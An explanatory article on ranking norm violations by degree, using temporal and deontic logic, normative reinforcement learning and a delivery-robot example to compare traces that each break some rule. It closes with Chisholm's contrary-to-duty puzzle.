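# Ranking norm violations by degree instead of sorting behaviour into compliant and non-compliant

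## What are traces, norms and violations?

Ranking norm violations by degree is a way of comparing an agent's possible courses of action when every one of them breaks some rule. A norm here is a rule about what an agent must, must not or may do, and which the agent is able to break. For example, a hospital's delivery robot may have orders to keep out of a restricted zone and to bring medicine to a clinic, on a day when the only open corridor runs through the zone. The robot will break one order or the other. A check that only sorts options into compliant and non-compliant would classify them all as non-compliant, so the robot needs an account of which breach is least bad. Work on such accounts draws on deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission, which Georg Henrik von Wright put into its modern form in 1951), the temporal logics that computer scientists use to describe how systems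 behave over time, and research into planning and machine learning.

### Traces and policies

To judge behaviour one needs a record of it. Divide the robot's errand into steps. At each step some simple statements are true and others false: the robot is in the zone, the horn is sounding, the robot is handing over the medicine. Logicians call these atomic propositions. A trace is the sequence of states and actions that the agent's behaviour produces, and for logical purposes one writes it down as the set of atomic propositions true at each step. Let an errand last six steps, numbered 0 to 5. A robot that leaves the depot, spends one step in the zone with its horn on and hands over the medicine on arrival produces the trace

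$$\{start\},\ \{zone, horn\},\ \{delivered\},\ \{\},\ \{\},\ \{end\}$$

where *start* and *end* mark the first and last steps, and *delivered* is true only in the step of the handover.

The usual model of a world that produces traces is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) uses a labelled version. (MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from several separate streams of reward and punishment.) A labelled MDP has five parts. $S$ is the set of states, and the function $A$ gives the actions available in each state. $Pr(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a)$ is the numerical reward for doing $a$ in $s$. The labelling function $L(s,a)$ returns the atomic propositions that are true when the agent does $a$ in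 $s$.

It matters where the labelling function puts its labels. An earlier paper, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni's *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), attached labels only to states, which caused problems with norms about actions. Under an obligation to stop at a red light, its first algorithm marked the state "red light" as bad before the driver had done anything. The algorithm also did not mark the state "driving" as bad under a ban on drinking while driving, although drinking in that state breaks the ban. Sounding a horn is an action too, so the robot's labels belong on pairs of a state and an action.

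A policy $\pi$ is a rule that tells the agent which action to take in each state. Reinforcement learning looks for a policy with the highest value, where the value of a policy from state $s$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows $\pi$:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,\pi(s_t)) \;\middle|\; s_0=s\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy and a starting state determine a single trace if the world is deterministic. With randomness, such as corridor doors that jam at random, the same policy can produce many traces, so it has an expected number of violations rather than a fixed one.

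### Statements about traces

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, adds two operators to ordinary "not", "and" and "or". One is next, written $\mathsf{X}$, and the other is until, written $\mathsf{U}$. Pnueli's traces never end. An errand does, so the version that fits the robot is LTLf, the same language read over finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), define truth at a step $i$ of a trace whose final step is *last*:

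- An atomic proposition $p$ is true at $i$ if it belongs to the set of propositions at step $i$. "Not" and "and" work as usual.
- $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ is true at $i$ if $i$ comes before *last* and $\varphi$ is true at $i+1$.
- $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ is true at $i$ if $\psi$ is true at some step $j$, no earlier than $i$ and no later than *last*, and $\varphi$ is true at every step from $i$ up to but not including $j$.

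Two more operators can be defined using until. "Eventually $\varphi$", written $\mathsf{F}\varphi$, abbreviates $true\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$. "Always $\varphi$", written $\mathsf{G}\varphi$, abbreviates $\neg\mathsf{F}\neg\varphi$ and means that $\varphi$ is true at every step from here on. A formula is true of a whole trace if it is true at step 0. So $\mathsf{F}\,delivered$ is true of the trace above because the handover happens at step 2, and $\mathsf{G}\neg zone$ is false because $zone$ is true at step 1.

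Whether a trace is finite affects both when a formula can be shown false and what it means. On an endless trace, no finite stretch of observation can show that "eventually the medicine arrives" is false, because the robot might still turn up. On a finite trace, the statement is false if the medicine has not arrived by the last step. "Always eventually $\varphi$" means on an endless trace that $\varphi$ keeps recurring. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace it only means that $\varphi$ is true at the last step, because no later step follows. An instruction that the robot should always eventually be at its charger would then only require it to end the day there.

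Software checks such formulas by turning them into automata. A deterministic finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of internal states, one of which is the starting state and some of which are marked as accepting. It reads the trace one step at a time, and the set of propositions at each step determines which state it moves to next. Every LTLf formula has such an automaton, which ends in an accepting state on exactly the traces for which the formula is true. *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026), which applies the method to robot planning, describes the automaton as a monitor for the formula. LTL over endless traces needs a Büchi automaton instead, because there is no last state to inspect. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), on turning requirements into formal specifications, uses LTLf because the missions of physical systems have an end.

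The automaton for "at some step the robot is in the zone without its horn on", $\mathsf{F}(zone \wedge \neg horn)$, needs only two states. It stays in the starting state until a step contains *zone* and lacks *horn*, then moves to the accepting state and remains there. In the worst case, the automaton can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula, but Neufeld and colleagues (2025) observe that the translation stays manageable for most norms, because their formulas contain few temporal operators and little nesting.

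The automaton also lets an MDP handle norms that depend on the past, for instance on whether the robot has already delivered. What happens next in an MDP depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include any history the norms require. Pairing each state of the world with the current state of each automaton adds this history, but it makes the model larger because the numbers of states multiply.

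### Obligations, permissions and their violation

The basic expression in most of this literature is the conditional obligation $O(p\mid q)$, which means that $p$ is obligatory when $q$ holds. A state violates this obligation if $q$ is true and $p$ is false there, and a trace violates it if at least one of its states does. In an unconditional obligation, $q$ is always true. A prohibition is an obligation that $p$ be false, so $O(\neg p\mid q)$ forbids $p$ when $q$ holds.

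Permission can be weak or strong. In the weak sense, $p$ is permitted if there is no obligation to refrain from it. A strong permission is an exception that suspends an obligation or prohibition. For example, if the robot may enter the zone with an escort, the ban on entering becomes $O(\neg zone\mid\neg escort)$. Writing exceptions into the condition this way becomes tedious when there are many of them. An agent can leave either kind of permission unused but cannot violate it.

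Because of this asymmetry, no LTL formula can represent an obligation, as Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni prove. For example, the formula for "the robot always keeps out of the zone" does not represent the norm "the robot ought to keep out of the zone". Suppose that some formula $\varphi$ did represent $O(p\mid q)$ and was true of exactly the traces that comply with it. Its negation $\neg\varphi$ would then represent "$p$ is not obligatory when $q$ holds", which is a permission. Every trace complies with a permission, so any trace that complies with the obligation also complies with the permission. Both $\varphi$ and $\neg\varphi$ would then have to be true of that trace, which is a contradiction. The proof assumes only that it is possible to comply with at least one obligation.

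Temporal logic can pick out the traces on which an agent keeps or breaks a norm. A compliance specification is a formula true of exactly the traces that violate no norm in a given set. For a single obligation $O(p\mid q)$, it is $\mathsf{G}(q\to p)$. A violation specification is a formula that becomes true when the agent violates one particular norm. For the same obligation, it is $\mathsf{F}(q\wedge\neg p)$.

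For one norm and one yes-or-no question, compliance and violation are interchangeable, since each is the negation of the other. The choice between them matters once somebody assigns numbers to them. In machine learning, a restraining bolt is a set of LTLf formulas with a reward for making each of them true. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, replaced the rewards for compliance with penalties for violation because rewards cause a problem with conditional norms. A robot parked at the depot complies with "sound the horn in the zone" for as long as it stays parked, so a robot rewarded for compliance can collect more reward by prolonging its run. With penalties for violation, a norm that has not been triggered has no effect on the robot's total reward.

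A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force when the agent violates another obligation. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) calls the violated obligation primary and the one triggered by the violation secondary. In a game that Neufeld and colleagues use for their experiments, a travelling merchant must keep out of dangerous areas, but if it is in one and bandits attack, it must give up its goods. The rule about the horn has the same structure, because it binds only a robot that is in the zone and has therefore already broken the ban on entering. Contrary-to-duty obligations guide agents in sub-ideal situations, which are those where the agent has violated at least one norm.

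A normative conflict is a situation in which the norms in force cannot all be obeyed. The simplest case is a pair of orders to do $p$ and not to do $p$. More often the orders are logically consistent, but circumstances prevent both from being obeyed. "Never enter the zone" and "eventually deliver" are compatible as formulas, and a second corridor would let the robot satisfy both. Timing can also cause a conflict. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who tests positive while in quarantine and must report the quarantine before testing negative. Another rule forbids anyone who is violating quarantine from reporting that they are in it. A patient who delays the report and then breaks quarantine can avoid the conflict for a while by delaying further, but at the deadline reporting becomes both obligatory and forbidden.

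### Obligations with deadlines

Obligations fall due in different ways, and the quarantine case depends on this difference. In the formulas below, $q$ is the trigger, $p$ is what the agent must bring about or maintain, and $d$ is the deadline. The violation specifications come from Neufeld and colleagues (2025).

A punctual obligation is due at once, in the very step that triggers it. Its violation specification is the one already given, $\mathsf{F}(q\wedge\neg p)$.

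A maintenance obligation requires $p$ at every step from the trigger until the deadline. Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007), in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, give the example of a bank customer who must keep a positive balance for 30 days after opening an account. Overdrawing on any one of those days is a violation, and the deadline merely ends the obligation. The specification is

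$$\mathsf{F}\big(q\wedge(\neg d\ \mathsf{U}\ \neg p)\big)$$

or in words: at some point the trigger occurs, and from there $p$ fails before the deadline has passed. Governatori and colleagues note that prohibitions form a large class of maintenance obligations, since to avoid a bad state is to maintain its absence.

An achievement obligation requires $p$ only once, at a time of the agent's choosing, so long as it happens before the deadline. Their example is an invoice that the customer must pay within 30 days. Nothing that the customer does on day 12 can violate it. The violation occurs when the deadline arrives and $p$ has not happened:

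$$\mathsf{F}\big(q\wedge(\neg p\ \mathsf{U}\ d)\big)$$

This formula counts an action in the deadline step itself as too late, because the definition of until requires $\neg p$ only at the steps before $d$. In the logic of Soldà and colleagues, acting in the deadline step still fulfils the obligation. Neither convention is wrong, but two teams that both write "deliver by the end" under different conventions could disagree about whether a trace contains a violation.

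Some obligations persist after a missed deadline. An unpaid invoice, for example, must still be paid after its due date. The obligation to deliver a wedding cake lapses once the party is over, because the cake is no longer useful, though a claim for damages may perhaps replace it. Governatori and colleagues therefore treat persistence after the deadline as a separate parameter of an achievement obligation. Maintenance obligations do not persist after their deadlines.

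### Three norms and five traces

The robot's norms can now be exact, each with its violation specification.

- **N1:** keep out of the restricted zone. This is a maintenance obligation that runs until the end of the errand, and its specification reduces to $\mathsf{F}\,zone$.
- **N2:** if in the zone, sound the horn in that step. This is the punctual obligation $O(horn\mid zone)$, contrary-to-duty with respect to N1, with the specification $\mathsf{F}(zone\wedge\neg horn)$.
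- **N3:** deliver the medicine before the end. This is an achievement obligation that *start* triggers, with the specification $\mathsf{F}\big(start\wedge(\neg delivered\ \mathsf{U}\ end)\big)$.

N3 marks its deadline with a separate label, *end*, although LTLf can define the last step without one, as the step with no next step ($\neg\mathsf{X}\,true$). The label is there because an automaton that follows the errand as it unfolds has no information about whether another step is coming, so it would treat every step as the last. The label marks the deadline as sunset does for the merchant, who has to reach the market before dark.

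The specifications still give only a yes or a no for each norm. Once the robot has entered the zone, $\mathsf{F}\,zone$ is true of the trace, and two further steps in the zone don't change that. To count violations, Neufeld and colleagues reset the automaton. Whenever it is about to enter an accepting state, they record one violation and send the automaton back to the starting state for punctual and achievement obligations, or back to the state it has just left for maintenance obligations, which remain in force until their deadline. A robot that spends three steps in the zone therefore counts as violating N1 three times.

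Counting violations also requires a fixed list of norms. Soldà and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Suppose we treat a deadline as an obligation attached to a temporal formula, and let obligations carry over to whatever that formula implies. Paying by January implies paying by February, by March and by every later date, so an agent that never pays also breaks an obligation for each later date, though nobody stated those obligations. The counts below cover only the three stated norms.

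The only route from depot to clinic crosses the zone, and these are five things the robot might do in its six steps:

| Trace | What the robot does | N1 | N2 | N3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Stays at the depot throughout | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| T2 | Crosses the zone in one step with the horn on, then delivers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| T3 | Crosses the zone in one step without the horn, then delivers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
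| T4 | Spends three steps in the zone with the horn on, then delivers | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| T5 | Enters the zone for one step without the horn, turns back and never delivers | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No row is all zeros, and no row could be on this map, because N1 and N3 conflict. Any trace with a zero under N3 has at least a one under N1. N2 is not part of the conflict, because a robot in the zone can always sound its horn. The number under N2 can't exceed the number under N1, because N1 counts every step in the zone and N2 counts only the silent ones.

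The columns do not share a unit. N1 and N2 count steps, but N3 is triggered only once, at the start of the errand, so its value cannot exceed one however much the clinic needed the medicine. Even the 3 in T4 depends on the decision to count steps. If we counted visits to the zone instead, it would be 1, and T4 would have the same row as T2.

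## Why does a yes-or-no verdict on traces fall short?

The delivery robot's three norms combine into one compliance specification:

$$\mathsf{G}\neg zone\ \wedge\ \mathsf{G}(zone\to horn)\ \wedge\ \mathsf{F}\,delivered$$

In words, the robot is never in the zone, it sounds its horn whenever it is in the zone, and at some step it delivers. (The last part is slightly more lenient than N3, because it accepts a delivery in the very last step. None of the five traces has a delivery that late, so the difference doesn't matter here.)

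T1 fails because the robot never delivers. T2, T3 and T4 fail because the robot enters the zone, and T5 fails on all three parts. Any other trace on this map would fail too, since the robot can't deliver without crossing the zone.

The usual way to train an agent on such a formula is to pair its automaton with the MDP and search for the policy most likely to end in an accepting state. Here that probability is 0 for every policy, so every policy is optimal. The search could return T2 or, just as correctly, T5, in which the robot trespasses silently and then fails to bring the medicine.

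A yes-or-no verdict is barely more useful when the environment occasionally makes compliance possible. Suppose a second corridor that avoids the zone is open one day in a hundred, and the robot can see whether it is open. The best policies all use the corridor when it is open, so they now satisfy the formula with probability 0.01. On the other ninety-nine days, the formula still gives no reason to prefer any of the five traces to another.

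The same thing happens while an errand is still under way. Natasha Alechina, Mehdi Dastani and Brian Logan, in their survey of norm verification for the Journal of Applied Logics' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), describe a monitor that evaluates unfinished traces. Its verdict is "satisfied" if every continuation makes the formula true, "violated" if no continuation does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Once the robot steps into the zone, the verdict stays "violated" whether the robot leaves or lingers, and whether or not it uses its horn. So the formula can no longer guide the robot from the step where N2, the norm about the horn, starts to apply.

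### Harmless and harmful failures

A specification can also steer an agent badly even when it can be satisfied. *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) gives a minimal example. (ω-regular specifications describe infinite traces and include everything LTL can express.) An agent has two actions. Action $a$ reaches the target half the time and never leads to an unsafe state. Action $b$ reaches the target 60% of the time and otherwise ends in an unsafe state. The formula "never unsafe, and eventually at the target" is true with probability 0.5 under $a$ and 0.6 under $b$, so the optimal policy is $b$, despite its 40% chance of ending in an unsafe state.

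If $a$ fails, the agent merely doesn't arrive, but if $b$ fails, it ends up in the state the designers wanted it to avoid. The formula is false in both cases, so this difference doesn't affect the choice.

Wagner and colleagues propose fixing this by splitting the formula into an objective and a constraint. The agent maximises the probability of reaching the target, subject to avoiding unsafe states with probability at least 0.9. Since $b$ is unsafe 40% of the time, the agent may choose it with probability at most $0.1/0.4 = 1/4$, which gives a success rate of $0.75\times0.5+0.25\times0.6=0.525$. No single formula of this class could express the same problem, because such a formula always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, and here the agent has to randomise to do best.

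Suppose the robot's designers apply this remedy by requiring it to keep out of the zone with probability at least 0.9 and, within that limit, to maximise deliveries. The robot will in effect choose at random each day, staying at the depot nine days in ten on average and crossing the zone on the others. When it crosses, nothing in these instructions makes it sound its horn or leave the zone quickly. The designers could add a constraint about the horn, but a limit on the probability of entering the zone does not limit how long the robot stays there.

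### Is temporal logic to blame?

One might suspect that the trouble lies in temporal logic itself. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argued that it might not suit real-life norms at all. His example is a fictional Privacy Act, based on Australian law, with three sections:

- Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
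- Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

A company with no court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the collection of personal information. But the company never had permission to collect personal information, so its collection of medical information remains illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and they all agreed.

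To express the Act in LTL, he translated "$A$ is forbidden" as $\mathsf{G}\neg A$. Deontic logicians usually define permission as the absence of an obligation to the contrary, so "$A$ is permitted" became $\neg\mathsf{G}\neg A$, which is equivalent to $\mathsf{F}A$, meaning that $A$ happens at some point. Using these translations and a special operator for compensating a violation, he wrote the Act as four formulas. All four are true of the company's trace, so a check against them would clear the company. Governatori and Hashmi (2015), in *No Time for Compliance*, made the same complaint about software that checks business processes, and Governatori still defended the view in the abstract of a talk from 2017 or later.

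Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, put the blame on the translation. It turns "with a court order you may collect personal information" into "with a court order you will collect it". It turns the third section into "if nobody ever collects personal information, nobody ever collects medical information", which is trivially true once the company has collected some personal information. That is how the medical offence escapes. Their alternative is to leave the norms untranslated and write formulas that sort the traces:

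- Fully compliant: $\mathsf{G}\big(order\vee(\neg personal\wedge\neg medical)\big)$
- Weakly compliant: $\mathsf{F}(\neg order\wedge personal)\ \wedge\ \mathsf{G}\big((\neg order\wedge personal)\to\mathsf{F}\,destroy\big)\ \wedge\ \mathsf{G}(\neg order\to\neg medical)$
- Violating: $\mathsf{F}\big(\neg order\wedge(medical\vee(personal\wedge\neg\mathsf{F}\,destroy))\big)$

Every trace falls into exactly one of these classes, and the company's trace is violating, as the lawyers said.

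Governatori anticipated this reply. He conceded that his paradox shows only that one formalisation fails, and that someone could work out which traces are legal and then write formulas to fit. But he thought this would be useless, because people would have to do all the legal reasoning before writing the formulas, and checking the traces against formulas derived from them could not reveal anything new.

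Both sides have a point, but the reply bears on the question of degrees because it uses three categories. The Journal of Applied Logics survey describes the middle one as a small violation that would deserve a small sanction. So the defenders of LTL needed more than a yes-or-no verdict to handle this Act. The middle category is still coarse. A company that collects information illegally every day for a year and destroys it all on the last day falls into the same category as a company that collected illegally only once, because a single act of destruction at the end comes after every collection. Alechina and colleagues do note that a real rule would set a time limit.

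Governatori's diagnosis also applies beyond LTL. Suppose a logic divides situations into legal and illegal, and treats an act as permitted if it occurs in at least one legal situation. A violation followed by its compensation leads to a situation that is in some sense legal, so the violation itself counts as permitted. Governatori says the paradox is easy to replicate in standard deontic logic and conjectures that other logics built this way have a counterpart.

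### What a formula can represent

Neufeld and colleagues (2022) settled part of the dispute by distinguishing two possible meanings of "representing a norm". An explicit representation would be an operator $\mathcal{O}(p,q)$, built from the vocabulary of LTL, that behaves as "$p$ is obligatory when $q$ holds" should. An implicit representation is just a compliance specification.

An operator that is either true or false of a trace cannot explicitly represent an obligation. Its negation would have to represent a permission, and both the operator and its negation would then be true of any trace that complies with the obligation, which is a contradiction.

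That proof assumes that no trace can violate a permission. The assumption is hard to dispute as a claim about the agent's own conduct, since a robot that may enter the zone but stays out has violated nothing. A guard who turns the robot away could act against the permission, but the guard's conduct is not part of the robot's trace. A sceptic could instead say that "the robot is not obliged to keep out" describes the rule book, so a trace neither complies with it nor violates it, in which case the proof would fail.

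The conclusion still seems safe. $\mathsf{G}\neg zone$ is false of T2, so its negation is true of T2. If the formula meant "the robot ought to keep out", its negation would mean that the robot in T2 had no such obligation, and entering the zone would have abolished the ban on entering. But an obligation stays in force when somebody breaks it. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reports a related argument. If $\mathsf{G}p$ meant that $p$ is obligatory, then breaking the obligation would produce a contradiction, from which anything follows, and the agent could do as it liked.

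Implicit representation works much better. The 2022 paper includes an algorithm that generates the compliance specification automatically. It passes each set of labels that a state could have, together with the norms, to a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, in which rules can have exceptions and override one another. If the prover can derive that something is obligatory but cannot derive that it is true, the algorithm marks that set of labels as bad. The specification requires the agent to avoid every state with a bad set of labels. With $n$ atomic propositions there are $2^n$ sets to check, but the algorithm only has to run once, before training.

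Neufeld and colleagues tested the approach on a merchant who gathers wood and ore in a forest and sells them at a market. In one version, the merchant must not cause deforestation. Picking up wood counts as deforestation, but the merchant may do it while carrying no wood. In a harder version, cutting a tree also counts, and permission to pick up wood implies permission to cut, the same pattern that caused trouble in the Privacy Act. The resulting formulas allow the merchant to take wood from only one tree, as intended.

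The formulas are flawed because labels are attached only to states. "Cutting a tree" is written as "a tree here now, wood here next", which also describes walking from a tree to a neighbouring cell where wood is already lying. A merchant carrying wood is then forbidden to enter that cell.

This partly answers Governatori's objection, since a machine can do the reasoning that he assigned to people. But the machine does that reasoning in a deontic logic and uses LTL only to record the result.

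### Full and weak compliance

The merchant with the trees has no contrary-to-duty obligations. When a set of norms includes one, "compliant" can mean two things. Neufeld and colleagues call a trace fully compliant if it violates no obligation, and weakly compliant if, for every obligation $O(p\mid q)$ that it violates, it complies with a secondary norm whose trigger is exactly that violation, $q\wedge\neg p$.

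When no other obligation conflicts with a primary norm or its secondary norm, each definition makes one of the two norms pointless.

If a specification requires full compliance, adding the secondary norm doesn't change which traces satisfy it, because a trace that never violates the primary norm never triggers the secondary one. In the robot's specification, $\mathsf{G}(zone\to horn)$ is true whenever $\mathsf{G}\neg zone$ is true, so deleting the part about the horn leaves the same set of compliant traces.

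Suppose that no other norm comes into force because the primary obligation does, and that the secondary norm has no contrary-to-duty norm of its own. Then a trace that keeps the secondary norm is weakly compliant whether or not it keeps the primary one. With only N1 and N2, for example, a robot can enter the zone any number of times and still be weakly compliant, as long as its horn is on.

Because of the condition on the secondary norm, removing N1 can change the verdict on a trace. Suppose a robot that forgets to sound its horn must report the lapse. With N1 on the list, a robot that enters silently and then reports is not weakly compliant, because it broke both N1 and the norm meant to make up for breaking it. Without N1, the only violation is the silent entry, which the report makes up for, so the same trace is weakly compliant.

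When applied to all three norms, weak compliance separates T2 and T4, in which the robot crosses with its horn on and delivers, from the other three traces. This is better than a five-way tie, but it still treats one step in the zone the same as three, and the robot would have no reason to use the second corridor if it opened.

### The pacifist merchant

Another case in the same paper shows both failures on one map. The merchant is now a pacifist, who must avoid dangerous areas and, if in one, must negotiate with the bandits by handing over its goods. It cannot avoid one dangerous area on the way out, but it could bypass a second by taking a less rewarding route.

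With full compliance, the algorithm's output reduces to "never be in danger". The merchant can't leave its home area, because every way out leads through danger. For weak compliance, Neufeld and colleagues delete the primary norm and run the algorithm again. The new formula only requires that a merchant in danger have goods and be without them in the next step, and the most rewarding path that satisfies it goes through both dangerous areas. Read literally, a merchant who enters danger without goods also violates the formula, since it has nothing to give up. The intended behaviour is in between. The merchant should enter only the danger it can't avoid, and hand over its goods there. The normative supervisor, an earlier system by Neufeld and others that filters the agent's actions step by step, did produce that behaviour.

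Neufeld and colleagues picked the best compliant paths for the two formulas by hand, because the tool that would have enforced the formulas was still under development. The comparison therefore illustrates what the formulas allow, which already follows from the logic. It provides no evidence about what a trained agent would do with a specification it cannot satisfy.

Some definitions of compliance can count a robot that stays at the depot as a success. *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2013) describes agents that adapt to new norms, and a weak form of compliance in its framework lets an agent abort its execution to prevent a violation. That works if stopping breaks no norm, but a robot that stops at the depot produces T1, and the clinic goes without its medicine.

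### The case for a plain yes or no

For some purposes, people need a yes or no. Engineers write a safety property as $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ to require that some bad event never occurs, and they want to know whether a system can ever break it. The Journal of Applied Logics survey distinguishes sanctions, which follow a violation, from regimentation, which makes the violation impossible. A program that regiments a norm blocks an operation or halts the system. To do so, it has to determine whether the operation is forbidden, but not how bad it would be. Similarly, a court has to find that there was an offence before a judge can make the sentence fit it.

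People, or the agents they build, may also treat a grade as permission to trade violations against other goals. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016), a paper on norms that change with circumstances, treats norms as hard constraints but sketches a softer version in which agents may take destructive actions and high costs are meant to discourage them. An agent with enough to gain will take those actions anyway. If a step in the zone loses the robot 10 points and a detour through a permitted corridor loses it 15, the robot will go through the zone every time. Neufeld and colleagues raise the same concern about weak compliance, saying that the rule "if you kill, kill gently" shouldn't license gentle murder.

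This objection is good against penalties that can be traded off against reward, but weaker against degrees in general. A ranking can place every compliant trace above every non-compliant one and compare violations only with other violations. Under such a ranking, no reward can justify a violation while a compliant option exists.

A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't stop an agent from trading safety for success when outcomes depend on chance. In the example from Wagner and colleagues, an agent following the binary formula would accept a 40% risk of an unsafe state to gain ten percentage points of success. To prevent this trade, the designers would have to state the safety limit separately and require it with probability 1, which forces the agent to choose $a$. The same requirement would rule out any delivery on the robot's map, which may be right if the zone contains explosives but is plainly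 wrong if it contains wet paint.

### One formula for each norm

Temporal logic can still be used to describe single norms, but joining the three formulas with "and" and keeping only the result loses the information. Neufeld's dissertation notes that when every option breaks some norm, one would like to know how much a trace violates, and LTL alone has no measure of that. The separate formulas can be used to build one.

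| Trace | One formula for all norms | Weak compliance | N1 | N2 | N3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | false | no | kept | kept | broken |
| T2 | false | yes | broken | kept | kept |
| T3 | false | no | broken | broken | kept |
| T4 | false | yes | broken | kept | kept |
| T5 | false | no | broken | broken | broken |

The last three columns give a partial ranking without any weights. In T3 the robot breaks N2 as well as the one norm it breaks in T2, and in T5 it breaks N3 as well as every norm it breaks in T3. If breaking an additional norm makes a trace worse, then T2 is better than T3, and both T3 and T1 are better than T5.

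Counting violations, as the resetting automata do, separates T2 from T4, which the table leaves tied. But T4 no longer ranks above T3, as it did when we compared only which norms the robot breaks. The robot trespasses for three steps in T4 and one in T3, but in T4 it sounds its horn throughout, so neither trace is better on every norm. Neither method can rank T1 against T2, because the robot breaks only the order to deliver in T1 and only the ban on entering in T2. To choose between them, somebody has to decide how much the ban matters compared with the medicine.

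## What ought an agent to do after it has broken a norm?

A robot that has entered the restricted zone must still decide whether to sound its horn and whether to go on to the clinic or turn back. N2, the norm about the horn, is meant for this situation. Norms of this kind proved surprisingly hard to express in a logic of obligation, and much of the interest in degrees of failure within deontic logic comes from attempts to express them.

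### Ideal worlds and all the others

Most introductions to the subject teach standard deontic logic (SDL), which interprets obligations through possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way that things could go, so for the robot it amounts to a trace. From the standpoint of any given world, some worlds are ideal. The formula $Op$, "it ought to be that $p$", is true if $p$ holds in all of those ideal worlds, which Warmke, in *From Ideal Worlds to Ideality*, gives as the common treatment of obligation. SDL also assumes that there is always at least one ideal world. Three principles follow:

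- **Detachment:** if $Op$ and $O(p\to q)$ are true, so is $Oq$.
- **Consequence:** if $p$ logically implies $q$, then $Op$ implies $Oq$.
- **No conflicts:** $Op$ and $O\neg p$ are never both true, because $p$ cannot be both true and false in an ideal world.

If N1 is written as $O\neg zone$, the rule about the horn is as redundant as it was in the compliance specification. No ideal world contains a robot in the zone, so $O(zone\to horn)$ follows from N1 alone. But $O(zone\to\neg horn)$ also follows, as does an obligation to run over a nurse if in the zone. Since N1 implies every obligation of this form, these obligations can't guide a robot that has entered the zone.

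SDL does not rank worlds that fall short of the ideal, so it treats T2 (one step in the zone with the horn on) and T3 (the same without the horn) alike, as not ideal. No trace on the robot's map keeps all three norms, so any world that does keep them must contain another route to the clinic. SDL would then base the robot's obligations on a building with a different layout from the one it is in.

### Chisholm's puzzle

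The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the classic example in *Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic* (1963). It has four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go to the aid of his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

These seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. A good translation into logic should preserve both features.

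Let $g$ mean that Jones goes and $t$ that he tells them. The translation closest to the English is $Og$, $O(g\to t)$, $\neg g\to O\neg t$ and $\neg g$. By detachment, $Og$ and $O(g\to t)$ give $Ot$. Jones stays at home, so $\neg g\to O\neg t$ gives $O\neg t$. Jones therefore ought to tell his neighbours and ought not to tell them, which SDL rules out.

The obvious repair is to move the $O$ in one of the conditionals. Suppose "if he goes, he ought to tell them" becomes $g\to Ot$. In classical logic a conditional with a false "if" part is true, so this formula follows from the mere fact that Jones stays at home. Or suppose that "if he does not go, he ought not to tell them" becomes $O(\neg g\to\neg t)$. That follows from $Og$, because no ideal world contains a Jones who stays at home. There are only four combinations:

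| If he goes | If he does not go | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $O(g\to t)$ | $\neg g\to O\neg t$ | Inconsistent |
| $g\to Ot$ | $\neg g\to O\neg t$ | $g\to Ot$ follows from $\neg g$ |
| $O(g\to t)$ | $O(\neg g\to\neg t)$ | $O(\neg g\to\neg t)$ follows from $Og$ |
| $g\to Ot$ | $O(\neg g\to\neg t)$ | Both conditionals follow from other sentences |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* argues against the alternative of dropping the principle that obligations never conflict. Jones would still face a dilemma about telling his neighbours, though nothing in the four sentences suggests one. Worse, if $Ot$ and $O\neg t$ are both true, there can be no ideal worlds. Everything is then vacuously true in all ideal worlds, so everything becomes both obligatory and forbidden.

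Even the consistent translation in the second row has an odd consequence, which the encyclopedia illustrates with a promise. Suppose you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and you ought to apologise when you meet her on Saturday if you break the promise. If you do break it, it follows in SDL that you have a single obligation to keep your promise and apologise for not keeping it. Logicians call this the pragmatic oddity. In the robot example, the robot ought to be outside the zone and sounding its horn.

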